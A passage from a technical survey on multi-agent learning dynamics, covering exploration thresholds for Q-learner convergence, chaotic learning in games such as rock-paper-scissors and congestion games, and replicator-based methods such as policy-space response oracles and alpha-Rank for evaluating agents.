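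Exploration by one agent is enough to make the other switch actions. In the first game, if the partner's temperature stays near zero, the partner switches once the exploring agent's temperature exceeds about 1.44, because the exploring agent then plays the first action with a probability below two thirds. The theorem proves only that such games exist, so it doesn't show how common large gains or losses are.

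A second theorem explains why the change is permanent in these games. In a symmetric coordination game where the second action is risk-dominant, the first action earns an agent more only if its partner plays it with a probability above some threshold p, which is greater than one half. No symmetric rest point can have both agents playing the first action with a probability between one half and p, because the second action would then earn more and softmax would give the first a probability below one half. The rest points for all temperatures therefore form two separate pieces. Once exploration has moved the agents to the piece that contains the risk-dominant equilibrium, lowering the temperature can't return them to the other.

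The two pieces join when the agents' interests conflict. In the battle of the sexes, both agents want to choose the same action, but they disagree about which one. Leonardos and Piliouras simulated this game with two exploration schedules. One starts high and falls to zero, while the other starts low, peaks halfway through and then falls to zero. Changing only the second agent's schedule could change which equilibrium the pair reached.

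Larger games need a different tool, such as the potential function of a potential game. This is a single function of all the agents' actions that changes by the same amount as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone switches actions. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that Q-learners in potential games converge to quantal response equilibria, because the potential plus the sum of each agent's temperature times the entropy of its strategy never decreases as they learn. At high temperatures, this total has a single peak near uniform choice. As the temperature falls, more peaks appear, and the agents follow the peak they are on.

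The outcome with the highest potential may not give the agents the highest reward. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 1 and 3, the potential is 1 if both agents hunt stag, 2 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. Exploration therefore leads the agents to the peak where both hunt hare, which has the higher potential but earns them less.

Raising and then lowering exploration doesn't guarantee that agents reach even the highest potential. Leonardos and Piliouras tested a two-agent game with ten actions each and random potentials. They started 100 runs, one near each pair of actions. When both agents raised their exploration and lowered it again, every run reached the highest potential. When the second agent explored less, all 100 runs ended at the same inferior outcome, including those that had started near the best one.

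### How many agents

Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, proved that enough exploration makes Q-learners converge to a unique rest point in any game. With N agents, it is sufficient that every agent's temperature satisfies

τ > δ(N − 1)

The influence bound δ is the most that one agent can change another agent's reward for any action by switching its own action. The proof treats exploration as a bonus for random choice. When the temperature exceeds the bound, this bonus outweighs the agents' influence on one another, and the distance to the rest point shrinks along every path, as in zero-sum games.

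With two agents and equal temperatures, the exact thresholds show how cautious the bound is.

| Game | Temperature that guarantees convergence to a unique rest point | Temperature actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stag hunt (4, 1, 3) | 3 | 0.32 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | Any positive temperature |
| Matching pennies | 2 | Any positive temperature |

These figures assume small steps.

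Agents may earn little at a unique rest point. In the coordination game, agents at this point choose at random and earn 0.5, while agents with a low temperature can earn nearly 1. Hussain and colleagues measured the total reward in 35 random games with five actions per agent, first with five agents and then with seven. On average, the total reward fell as exploration increased, although not in every game. They also proved that when no-regret learners' average policies approach an equilibrium, the learners' long-run total reward is at least as high as at that equilibrium, even if the policies themselves never converge.

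### Which agents interact

The bound grows with N because it allows every agent to affect every other. In a network game, each agent plays only against its neighbours and adds up the rewards. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, proved that any one of three conditions is enough for convergence to a unique rest point:

| Each agent's temperature exceeds | Where the condition applies |
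|---|---|
| δₖ times the agent's own number of neighbours | Any network game |
| ½σ times the largest number of neighbours | Any network game with payoff matrices |
| ½σρ | Network games in which every pair plays the same matrix game |

Here δₖ is the influence bound for agent k alone, and σ is the largest factor by which the matrix A + B can stretch a vector for any pair of neighbours. If every pair plays a zero-sum game, σ is zero and any positive temperature is enough. The quantity ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair.

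The coordination game has σ = 2. If 50 agents play it with equal temperatures, the exact threshold is ρ/2, and the last two conditions give the following bounds.

| Network of 50 agents | Largest number of neighbours | Exact threshold | Bound using ρ | Bound using neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Star, with one agent at the centre | 49 | 3.5 | 7 | 49 |
| Fully connected | 49 | 24.5 | 49 | 49 |

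Adding agents does not change the threshold in the ring. The threshold grows with the square root of N − 1 in the star and in proportion to N − 1 in the fully connected network. Much of this growth occurs because each agent's rewards are summed over its neighbours, so an agent with 49 neighbours can receive up to 49 per round. If each agent received the average of these rewards instead, the exact threshold would be 0.5 in all three networks.

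Simulations of other games show the same pattern. In an earlier workshop paper, *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023) looked for the lowest temperature at which Q-learners settled from all ten starting points. They used two games with three actions, one of them a version of rock-paper-scissors in which ties have small payoffs. The threshold stayed flat as they added agents to a ring and rose in proportion to the number of agents in a fully connected network. It rose more slowly in a star, which led them to conjecture the bound based on ρ that they proved a year later.

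### Typical games and random networks

Guarantees have to cover the worst case, so they are a poor guide to typical games. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2023) instead estimates where learning becomes unstable on average. It draws payoffs at random, with a correlation between neighbours' payoffs that ranges from −1 (a zero-sum game) to 0 (unrelated payoffs), and gives every agent the same number of neighbours. As the number of actions tends to infinity, the boundary between stable and unstable learning depends on the correlation and the number of neighbours, but not on the total number of agents. Stable learning requires more exploration when agents have more neighbours or when the game is further from zero-sum.

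Hussain and Belardinelli's simulations with 50 actions per agent agreed with this pattern, although the measured thresholds were higher than the theory predicts. They attribute the gap to slow learners that had not settled after 75,000 rounds and so looked unstable. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with 50 agents, a temperature of about 0.3 was enough for learning to settle on a ring, while a fully connected network needed a much higher temperature.

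Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, extended the guarantees to random networks, where each pair of agents interacts with probability p. If every pair of neighbours plays the same game, the agents converge to a unique rest point with probability at least 1 − ε when

τ > σ [ (N − 1)p + √(2(N − 1)p(1 − p)L) + ⅔L ], where L = ln(2N/ε)

The first term in the brackets is the expected number of neighbours. The other two allow for the chance that the network is unusually dense.

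Leonte and colleagues ran 4,000 rounds of Q-learning on such networks. In one game, a version of rock-paper-scissors where ties give one agent 0.5 and the other −0.3, σ is 0.2. With p = 0.05 and more than 150 agents, all 50 simulations converged at a temperature below 2. For 150 agents and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires a temperature of about 4.9, of which the expected number of neighbours accounts for only 1.5. The formula uses σ where the 2024 bound has ½σ, which would lower the required temperature to about 2.4. When p was 0.75, learning could fail to converge with as few as 25 agents.

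Thresholds also rose with density in a game where payoffs differed from pair to pair, a case the theorem doesn't cover. In networks of 200 agents divided into five communities, the sparser communities settled at lower temperatures than the denser ones. This suggests that an engineer could give each community its own temperature instead of using the highest one everywhere.

If the expected number of neighbours stays fixed, the required temperature grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. For the rock-paper-scissors game above, increasing the number of agents from 150 to 15,000 raises the required temperature from 4.9 to about 6.1.

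## Chaos in learning

A group of learners can behave chaotically because the differential equation it follows has chaotic solutions, or because its steps are so large that it overshoots and stops following the equation. Smaller steps remove only the second kind of chaos, because they make the learners follow the equation more closely.

One learning rule covers most of the cases below. Each agent keeps a score for every action and applies softmax to the scores at a temperature of 1. After each round,

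sᵢ ← (1 − m)sᵢ + αuᵢ

where uᵢ is the expected payoff of action i, α is the step size and m is the fraction of the old score that the agent forgets. Economists know it as a simple form of "experience-weighted attraction". With m = 0 it is multiplicative weights. If α and m shrink together, the learners follow the Q-learning equation at a temperature of τ = m/α, so forgetting acts as exploration.

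### Why the equation needs three dimensions

Nearby chaotic paths separate exponentially yet stay within a bounded region, which is impossible in a plane. A differential equation gives each point only one direction of motion, so two paths never cross, and a path that winds around a region traps every path inside it. According to the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem, a bounded path in a plane must approach a rest point, a closed loop, or a chain of rest points joined by paths. In three dimensions, paths can pass over and under one another, so they can separate and fold back without crossing.

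Two agents with n actions each have a total of 2(n − 1) independent probabilities. Matching pennies, the stag hunt and every other two-agent game with two actions per agent therefore have two dimensions, too few for their learning equations to produce chaos. Rock-paper-scissors has four dimensions, and fixing the conserved quantity D still leaves three, which is enough for chaos to be possible.

Having enough dimensions doesn't guarantee chaos. Sato and Crutchfield expect no chaos when two agents play standard rock-paper-scissors, because further conserved quantities should confine each path to a smooth surface. But *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) reports a positive Lyapunov exponent, a sign of chaos, when three agents each play the standard game against the other two.

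### Rock-paper-scissors with paid ties

In 2002, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found chaos between two agents by changing the payoffs for a tie. A win still gives 1 and a loss −1, but a tie gives ε to the row agent and −ε to the column agent. The game remains zero-sum, and its equilibrium is still the even mix. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) summarises the finding by saying that paths cycle when ε is 0 and some are chaotic for any other value. The evidence for chaos came from computed Lyapunov exponents.

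Sato and Crutchfield illustrated the case ε = 0.5 with 23 starting points that all had the same D, about 0.74. Some paths stayed on smooth surfaces, while others scattered irregularly. In both examples below, the column agent starts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

| Row agent's starting probabilities | Path |
|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.05, 0.65 | Regular |
| 0.05, 0.35, 0.60 | Chaotic |

An engineer can't tell from the game alone whether learning will be chaotic. The average policies approach the Nash equilibrium even when the learning path is chaotic.

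Because these learners never forget, the equation preserves volume in log-ratio coordinates, and each positive Lyapunov exponent has a matching negative one. Sato and Crutchfield next gave both agents a memory decay rate of 0.01, fixed the row agent's tie payoff at 0.5, and varied the column agent's from −1 to 1. The decay shrinks volumes by about 4% per unit of time, so paths settle onto attractors, which are sets that draw in nearby paths. The agents reached a limit cycle at a column tie payoff of 0.025 and a chaotic attractor at −0.365. The largest Lyapunov exponent was positive over a significant part of the range.

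At −0.5 the game is exactly zero-sum, and the theorem of Leonardos and colleagues guarantees convergence at any positive temperature. But a small amount of exploration stabilises learning only in games very close to zero-sum. If the agents' sensitivity to rewards is 1, the temperature is 0.01. Linearising the equation then shows that the even mix is stable only while the two tie payoffs add up to between about −0.06 and 0.06. In the chaotic example they add up to 0.135.

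In *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023) added mistakes to several learning rules and obtained the replicator-mutator equation. Depending on the pattern of mistakes, these mutations either produced limit cycles and chaos or suppressed chaos and led the players to a Nash equilibrium.

### Random games with many actions

Rock-paper-scissors with nonzero payoffs for ties could be a rare exception. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) tested this by simulating two-player games with random payoffs. Each player had 50 actions, so the two policies together varied in 98 dimensions. The payoffs came from a normal distribution, scaled so that an action's expected payoff against a uniformly random opponent had a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the two players' payoffs, Γ, ranged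 from −1 (a zero-sum game) to 0 (unrelated payoffs).

The players used the scoring rule above with a step size of 0.01. Galla and Farmer varied Γ and the forgetting rate, averaged the results over at least ten games per setting, and computed Lyapunov exponents. They used the exponents to estimate each attractor's dimension, which measures how many independent quantities it takes to describe the motion on the attractor.

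Learning settled in games close to zero-sum when players forgot quickly. It tended to be chaotic when payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. Galla and Farmer could not explain why the attractors had the highest dimension at Γ ≈ −0.6 with almost no forgetting. In the most complex example, an action's probability could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² and later recover in a burst. Total payoffs alternated between calm periods and large swings, much as prices do in financial markets.

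Some runs stayed irregular for a long time and then suddenly converged to a fixed point, so a long transient can look like chaos in a finite simulation.

Galla and Farmer argue that the attractor's dimension matters because a player could collect data and learn to predict its opponent if the dimension is low, but would need an unreasonable amount of data if it is high. They conjecture that some games are impossible to learn with any algorithm. Their simulations can't test this because every player used the same family of learning rules.

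They also compared their settings with parameters other researchers had fitted to people playing games in laboratories. The pooled data suggest a temperature of about 0.03, which could place people in the chaotic region if the game is far from zero-sum. But those people chose among only a few actions, and the comparison assumes they would learn the same way with 50 actions.

### More than two players

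Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the study to p players. Simulation quickly becomes impractical as players are added. A game with ten players and ten actions each needs a hundred billion random payoffs. They therefore used fewer actions in games with more players, with 50 for two players, 12 for three, 6 for four and 4 for five. For each setting, they ran the rule from 500 random starting points and recorded how often it reached a fixed point.

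For larger games they used a method from statistical physics that averages over all random games as the number of actions tends to infinity. It gives the temperature below which a unique rest point becomes unstable. With unrelated payoffs, this temperature is √(e(p − 1)), where e is about 2.718. The same calculation shows how evenly the players choose at that temperature. The last column of the table gives the ratio of an action's probability to the median probability when the action is one standard deviation above the median on a logarithmic scale.

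| Players | Critical temperature | Ratio to the median probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.30 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4.95 | 1.4 |

With ten players, learning settles at a unique rest point only if the players explore so much that they barely favour their better actions.

The theory predicts where the rest point loses stability but not what replaces it. In simulations with positively correlated payoffs, the players settled at one of several fixed points. With negatively correlated payoffs, their learning was usually chaotic, and limit cycles were common near the boundary. Sanders and colleagues diagnosed chaos from extensive calculations of Lyapunov exponents that they don't present, and they acknowledge that chaos can be hard to distinguish from long cycles and transients. The evidence that learning fails to settle is therefore stronger than the evidence that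 it is chaotic.

With three or more players, learning became chaotic over a range of positive temperatures even in games whose payoffs always add up to zero. This is consistent with the convergence theorem for zero-sum networks, because that theorem applies when each agent's payoff is a sum over separate two-player games, and in these random games a payoff depends on everyone's action at once.

### Overshooting in a congestion game

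Large steps can cause chaos even in a game with a single variable. Suppose a very large number N of drivers choose between two roads every day, and a share x of them takes the first. Each driver's travel time is (1 − b)Nx on the first road and bN(1 − x) on the second. These times are equal at x = b, which is the only Nash equilibrium in which drivers use both roads and also minimises their total travel time.

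All drivers use multiplicative weights with the same step size α and the same starting policy, so x is also each driver's probability of taking the first road. That road costs N(x − b) more than the other. Writing x′ for the next day's share and a for αN, the rule becomes

ln(x′/(1 − x′)) = ln(x/(1 − x)) − a(x − b)

The replicator equation for this game always leads to b. But if a is large, so many drivers leave the busier road at once that the other road becomes even busier.

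To find when this happens, let x = b + d for a small deviation d. The log-odds then differ from their equilibrium value by about d/(b(1 − b)). One round subtracts ad, and converting back to probabilities gives

d′ ≈ d [ 1 − ab(1 − b) ]

The deviation shrinks only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the equilibrium becomes unstable when a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)). This threshold is 8 at b = 0.5, about 9.5 at b = 0.7 and about 22 at b = 0.9.

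Because a is the product of step size and traffic, any fixed step size becomes too large once there are enough drivers. At b = 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, the limit is 800 drivers. This result assumes that costs grow with the number of drivers. If costs depended only on the share of drivers on each road, adding drivers would change nothing.

### Why the average still equals the equilibrium

Adding up the rule over T rounds gives the average share x̄ exactly:

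x̄ − b = (1/(aT)) × [ log-odds at the start − log-odds after T rounds ]

When the path stays away from the edges, as it always does in this game, the log-odds remain bounded and the average approaches b at a rate of 1/T. The log-odds fall whenever x is above b. They rise when x is below b, but by less than ab in one round, so they can never go far above their equilibrium value. The same argument limits how far they can fall.

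An observer who measured only average traffic would therefore see the equilibrium split whether the drivers had settled, were alternating between the roads, or were behaving chaotically.

### From cycles to chaos

*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) proves that learners can cycle or become chaotic in congestion games with just two agents. In both of the paper's examples, the agents start with the same policy, which reduces each example to the rule above.

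In the example with a = 10 and b = 0.5, almost every starting point leads to a two-round cycle in which x alternates between about 0.145 and 0.855. In the other example, with a = 24 and b = 0.75, three rounds take x from 0.4 down to about 0.24, and from 0.5 up to about 0.997. Some starting point between 0.4 and 0.5 must therefore return exactly to where it began after three rounds. This point is near 0.42, and its cycle is 0.42, 0.9995 and 0.83, which average 0.75 as the formula requires.

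Li and Yorke proved that if a continuous rule on an interval has a cycle of three rounds, it also has cycles of every other length. It also has an uncountable set of starting points for which the paths from any two points come arbitrarily close infinitely often and move apart again infinitely often. Mathematicians call this Li-Yorke chaos.

These examples use very large step sizes, 10 and 40, with costs between 0 and 1. Chaos also depends on the form of the rule. Palaiopanos and colleagues showed that if the rule instead multiplies each weight by (1 − step size × cost), it converges in every congestion game, as long as these factors stay positive and the fixed points are isolated.

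*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) analysed the version with many drivers. At b = 0.5, a cycle of two rounds replaces the equilibrium once a exceeds 8, and nothing more complicated appears however large a gets. For any other b, the rule is Li-Yorke chaotic once a is large enough. At b = 0.7, increasing a turns the cycle of two rounds into one of four and eventually into chaos. Chotibut and colleagues extended the results to more than two roads, polynomial costs, drivers with different step sizes and large finite groups.

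Shrinking the step size over time helps only if it shrinks fast enough. With a fixed number of drivers, the usual guarantees eventually apply, but possibly only after a very long chaotic period. If traffic grows while the steps shrink, the parameter a can stay above the threshold forever.

### What instability costs the drivers

Chotibut and colleagues showed that the average total cost, relative to the lowest possible, is

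1 + Var(x)/(b(1 − b))

where Var(x) is the average of (x − b)² over time. At b = 0.5 this can be calculated from the cycle:

| a | Share on the first road | Cost relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Settles at 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | Alternates between 0.145 and 0.855 | 1.50 |
| 12 | Alternates between 0.07 and 0.93 | 1.74 |
| 20 | Alternates between 0.007 and 0.993 | 1.97 |

As a grows, almost all drivers take the same road each day and then switch together, which doubles their travel time compared with equilibrium. Each road is nearly full half the time and nearly empty the other half, so its average travel time is the same as at equilibrium. A driver who always used the same road would have about half the learners' average travel time. The learners' regret per round equals N times Var(x) and never shrinks to zero, because the step size is constant.

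The result limits a common argument in economics and computer science, that efficient equilibria lead to efficient outcomes. Every equilibrium in this game has the lowest possible total travel time, but this guarantees an efficient outcome only if the drivers reach an equilibrium or their regret vanishes, and neither happens here.

### Sensitivity in zero-sum games

Multiplicative weights with a constant step size spirals outwards in zero-sum games. Cheung and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* that it is also sensitive to its starting point. They tracked the volume of a small region of starting scores. The differential equation preserves this volume, but each finite step increases it.

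Matching pennies shows the effect exactly. In terms of the two agents' log-odds, one round multiplies the area of a small region by

1 + 16α²x(1 − x)y(1 − y)

Near the even mix, the area grows by a factor of 1 + α² each round, where α is the step size. With a step size of 0.01, the area doubles in about 6,900 rounds and the typical gap between paths doubles in about 13,900. For zero-sum games in general, Cheung and Piliouras found that the time for a small gap to double is at most proportional to 1/α², provided every action's probability stays above some fixed minimum. The exceptions are trivial games, in which each agent's best action doesn't depend on what the other agent does.

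The growing volume also gives another proof that play approaches the edge. A score can change by at most α in one round, so the volume that a region can fill grows only as a power of time. Exponential growth would eventually exceed this limit, so at least some paths from the region must reach policies where an action's probability is very small. Unlike the proofs based on D, this one treats games with and without an interior equilibrium the same way, and it still works if step sizes shrink slowly, for example as 1/√t.

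Cheung and Piliouras call this behaviour Lyapunov chaos. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) defines the term so that paths must separate exponentially only while they remain in a chosen region. The usual definition also requires the motion to stay bounded, and here the scores don't. Near the even mix in matching pennies, much of the separation comes from the outward spiral, which increases the gap between two paths and their distance from the centre at the same rate, so a forecast that is wrong by 1% of that distance is still wrong by about 1% later. Close to the edge, the area hardly grows. The theorem establishes that small errors grow, but it doesn't show that play is as unpredictable as in rock-paper-scissors with paid ties.

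### How common is chaos?

Simulations of random games support the claim that chaos is typical when there are many actions or players and little exploration. They are less informative about games that people design. The Q-learning equation converges in potential games and two-player zero-sum games, but drawing independent payoffs at random almost never produces either kind. Agents trained on a shared objective, for example, play a potential game, so the results for random games do not carry over to them.

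A cycle in a game's best replies can be a more specific warning sign. In matching pennies, for example, if the agents take turns switching to their best replies, they go through all four combinations of actions and return to the start. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Pangallo and colleagues showing that these cycles predict when six well-known learning rules fail to converge in random games. In a game with two actions per agent and independent random payoffs, the chance of a best-reply cycle is only one in eight. Learning can also fail to converge without being chaotic, as the loops in matching pennies show.

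Learning can be chaotic even in small games if it takes place in discrete steps. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos with two actions per player, although the attractors were low-dimensional, unlike those Galla and Farmer found. The paper also questions whether such results apply to people, who might notice a low-dimensional pattern and would probably change how they learn as the game went on.

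Forgetting can remove chaos from the congestion game. Bielawski and colleagues added a forgetting rate m to the drivers' rule, which multiplies the old log-odds by 1 − m before each update. They proved that, for large a, almost all paths end in a cycle of two rounds if b lies between (1 − m)/(2 − m) and 1/(2 − m). For b outside this range, the rule has Li-Yorke chaos.

| Forgetting rate | Values of b without chaos at large a | Value of a at which the rest point loses stability, for b = 0.5 |
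|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 only | 8 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 5 |

Forgetting therefore makes the drivers' behaviour simpler but less stable. They start to cycle at a smaller a, and their rest point moves away from the Nash equilibrium towards an even split. In simulations with b = 0.4, chaos began at a much larger a when m was 0.25 and never appeared when m was 0.5. According to Bielawski and colleagues, experiments consistently find that people forget to some degree, but the rate varies widely between games. The experiments also often find that people react strongly to payoff differences, which favours instability.

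Even where a theorem proves Li-Yorke chaos, an observer may never see it. The theorem guarantees an uncountable set of starting points with irregular paths, but the chance of picking one of them at random can be zero. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the congestion game without forgetting, if b is a fraction k/n in lowest terms and a is large enough, almost every path ends in a cycle of n rounds.

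The case b = 3/4 shows why. When a is large, x is usually close to 0 or 1. A round near 1 lowers the log-odds by about a/4, and a round near 0 raises them by about 3a/4, so one round near 0 balances three near 1. At a = 32, the drivers settle into a four-round cycle in which x is about 0.03, 1, 1 and 0.97. The rule also has a three-round cycle at this value of a, and therefore Li-Yorke chaos, but the three-round cycle doesn't attract typical paths.

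Other parameter values do produce visible chaos. Bielawski and colleagues give strong numerical evidence that near a = 31.05 and b = 0.375, typical paths spread over whole intervals of x without settling into a cycle. Small changes in the parameters can switch the drivers' behaviour between regular and chaotic. Several attractors can also exist at once. For example, at a = 26 and b = 0.3868, some starting points lead to a cycle of four rounds and others to a cycle of six. Research on such models continues, and *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) considers learners that are sensitive to risk.

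Chaotic paths can still have predictable statistics. If typical paths share the same long-run distribution of x, an engineer can use it to calculate the average of cost, regret or any other quantity that depends continuously on x, without forecasting x on any particular day. One long simulation is then enough to estimate these averages. If several attractors coexist, the averages can depend on the starting point, so the engineer needs simulations from many starting points.

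## Designing and evaluating agents with replicator models

In a stock market or a group of robots, agents have far too many possible actions to list in a payoff matrix. Researchers can still use the replicator equation if they treat a complete strategy, such as a trading method, as a single action. They estimate the payoffs by simulation, then use the equation to predict which strategies will spread.

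### Payoff tables over whole strategies

Bloembergen and colleagues describe the standard tool, a heuristic payoff table. Researchers choose a few strategies and simulate a group of n individuals for every possible split of the group among those strategies. The table records each strategy's average payoff in each case. Three strategies and six individuals give 28 cases, while ten strategies and ten individuals give 92,378.

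The replicator equation needs the payoff of each strategy in a large population with shares x. Imagine drawing n individuals at random from that population. If P(N) is the probability of drawing the division N, and uᵢ(N) is the payoff that the table records for strategy i, then the estimate is

fᵢ(x) = Σ P(N) uᵢ(N) / [1 − (1 − xᵢ)ⁿ]

The sum covers the divisions in which at least one individual uses strategy i, and the denominator is the probability of drawing such a division. The exponent must be n for the weights to add up to 1, although the survey prints the number of strategies there instead.

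One application models traders who can buy information about a stock's future value. The traders are uninformed, moderately informed or insiders, and the outcome depends on the price of information.

| Cost of information | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|
| None | Insiders take over |
| The same fee for any amount | Uninformed traders survive alongside insiders |
| A fee proportional to the amount | All three types coexist |

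A regulator could use such a model to predict how a tax on information would change the mix of traders.

Another application compares three methods that mobile robots use to avoid collisions. In the basic method, each robot rules out every velocity that would lead to a collision. In the reciprocal method, it makes half of the necessary correction and relies on the other robot for the rest. The third method is a hybrid. When robots took all obstacles into account, each method was stable once every robot used it. When they ignored distant obstacles, the reciprocal method lost to each of the others in a two-way comparison but was more robust when all three were present, so testing the methods only in pairs would have been misleading.

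Reducing the game to a table leaves out any change within a strategy. A trader in the model can switch from one method to another but cannot improve a method or invent a new one, and a single missing strategy could overturn the prediction. The payoffs also depend on the simulator and the group size. Finally, the equation assumes that agents move at replicator rates towards strategies with higher payoffs. The payoff tables in the trading and robot studies cannot test this assumption.

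### Adding strategies by reinforcement learning

Policy-space response oracles, a method from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, let the list of strategies grow. The method starts with one random policy per player and repeats three steps:

1. Choose a mixture of each player's existing policies, using the current payoff table.
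2. Train a new policy for each player by deep reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other players' mixtures.
3. Add the new policies to the table and estimate the missing payoffs by simulation.

The opponents' policies are fixed during training, so each learner faces a stationary problem.

Projected replicator dynamics, one way to choose the mixtures, takes small steps along the two-population replicator equation. Whenever a policy's share falls below γ/K, where K is the number of policies so far and γ is an exploration setting, the algorithm moves the mixture to the nearest one that meets this minimum. With ten policies and γ = 0.4, every policy keeps a share of at least 4%. New policies therefore keep playing against old opponents, which makes them less likely to fit one equilibrium too closely. The minimum also keeps a policy available in case a later policy makes it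 useful again, whereas the plain replicator equation would take a long time to revive a tiny share.

Lanctot and colleagues tested whether agents can play with partners they did not train with. In a game of laser tag, they trained pairs of independent learners several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired learners from different runs. They compared these learners with a parallel version of their method that does not store the full payoff table.

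| Map | Independent learners: own partner | Independent learners: new partner | Response oracles: own partner | Response oracles: new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.4 | 20.0 | 28.2 | 26.6 |
| Medium | 23.1 | 9.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 |
| Large | 20.2 | 5.7 | 18.7 | 15.9 |

Independent learners lost between 34% and 72% of their average reward with a new partner, compared with 5% to 15% for the response oracles. In two other games, where agents had little need to coordinate, changing partners made almost no difference.

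The laser-tag results support training against a mixture of opponents, but do not show that the replicator equation is the best way to choose that mixture. Leduc poker is a more direct test, and there projected replicator dynamics came closer to equilibrium than two other ways of choosing mixtures. An older method based on fictitious play eventually got even closer, but the response oracles won more against weak fixed opponents.

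The full payoff table becomes expensive with many players. Ten policies each require 100 entries for two players and 100,000 for five.

### α-Rank

Plots of the replicator equation can show only three or four strategies at once. A comparison of seven versions of the Go program AlphaGo required 35 plots, one for each group of three. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) later replaced the plots with a score for each agent.

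Their model has one population of m individuals for each player's role in the game, and everyone in a population starts with the same strategy. Very rarely, one individual switches to another strategy at random. Individuals then compare payoffs and tend to copy those who earn more, until the new strategy has either taken over its population or died out. If the new strategy earns d more than the old one, the chance that it takes over is

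(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd))

Here α is the strength of selection, not a learner's step size. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, a strategy takes over about 9.6% of the time if it earns 1 more, 2% of the time if it earns the same, and 0.07% of the time if it earns 1 less.

These chances define a random walk over the combinations of strategies. A combination's score is the long-run share of time the walk spends there. In large populations, the share x of the better of two strategies grows at a rate proportional to x(1 − x) tanh(αd/2). Under the replicator equation, the rate is x(1 − x)d, so the share moves in the same direction but at a different speed.

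α-Rank uses a large α, so the direction of each payoff difference matters much more than its size. For example, in a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, the Nash equilibrium plays the three actions with probabilities 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, but α-Rank gives each action a score of one third because each is eventually replaced by the next. These scores may be useful to an engineer who wants to know which agents survive. But they would be a poor guide to how often an agent should play each action, since an opponent could exploit an even mix.

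Among the versions of AlphaGo, the one that combined all three components received the entire score. Omidshafiei and colleagues also ranked 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero saved during training, and found that later versions were not always harder to displace. The computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of strategy combinations. It can therefore handle many agents in a two-player game, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players.

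*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) points out that the true payoff table is rarely known, so researchers must estimate it from observed games. Close contests are a problem because the method relies on which agent wins more often, not by how much. If one agent beats another 51% of the time, a sample of 100 games has roughly a 40% chance of showing the weaker agent ahead, and even 10,000 games leave a chance of about 2%. One such mistake can make a clear winner look like part of a cycle. Researchers still use the method, and *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies it to games that unfold over time.

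### From a desired equation to a learning rule

Researchers can also choose an equation with the behavior they want and derive a learning rule from it. Daniel Hennes and colleagues did this in 2010, as Bloembergen and colleagues report. In a two-state version of matching pennies, learners cycle if they follow state-coupled replicator dynamics. Hennes and colleagues added the exploration term from frequency-adjusted Q-learning to the equation and a corresponding term to the learning rule, and the new learners converged.

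Exploration normally leaves agents at a quantal response equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. Regularised Nash dynamics removes this error without lowering the temperature. It gives each agent a reference policy r and replaces the payoff of action i with

(Ay)ᵢ − τ ln(xᵢ/rᵢ)

The added part rewards the agent for staying close to the reference policy r. If r is uniform, the result is the Q-learning equation. In a zero-sum game, the agents converge to a single rest point. This point becomes the new pair of reference policies, and the process repeats.

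Each repetition brings the agents closer to the Nash equilibrium policies p and q. At the rest point, ln(xᵢ/rᵢ) equals (Ay)ᵢ/τ plus a constant. Averaging this over p and over x gives

D(p‖r) − D(p‖x) − D(x‖r) = (p·Ay − x·Ay)/τ

Adding the column agent's version leaves (p·Ay − x·Aq)/τ on the right. This cannot be negative, because the row agent earns at least the value of the game by playing p and at most that value against q. The total distance from equilibrium therefore falls by at least the divergence between the new and old policies.

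The next table applies the method to the two-agent test game of Leonardos and colleagues, with the temperature fixed at 1.

| Reference policies | Row agent's probability of heads | Column agent's probability of heads | Combined gain from best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| After 1 update | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| After 2 updates | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| After 3 updates | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
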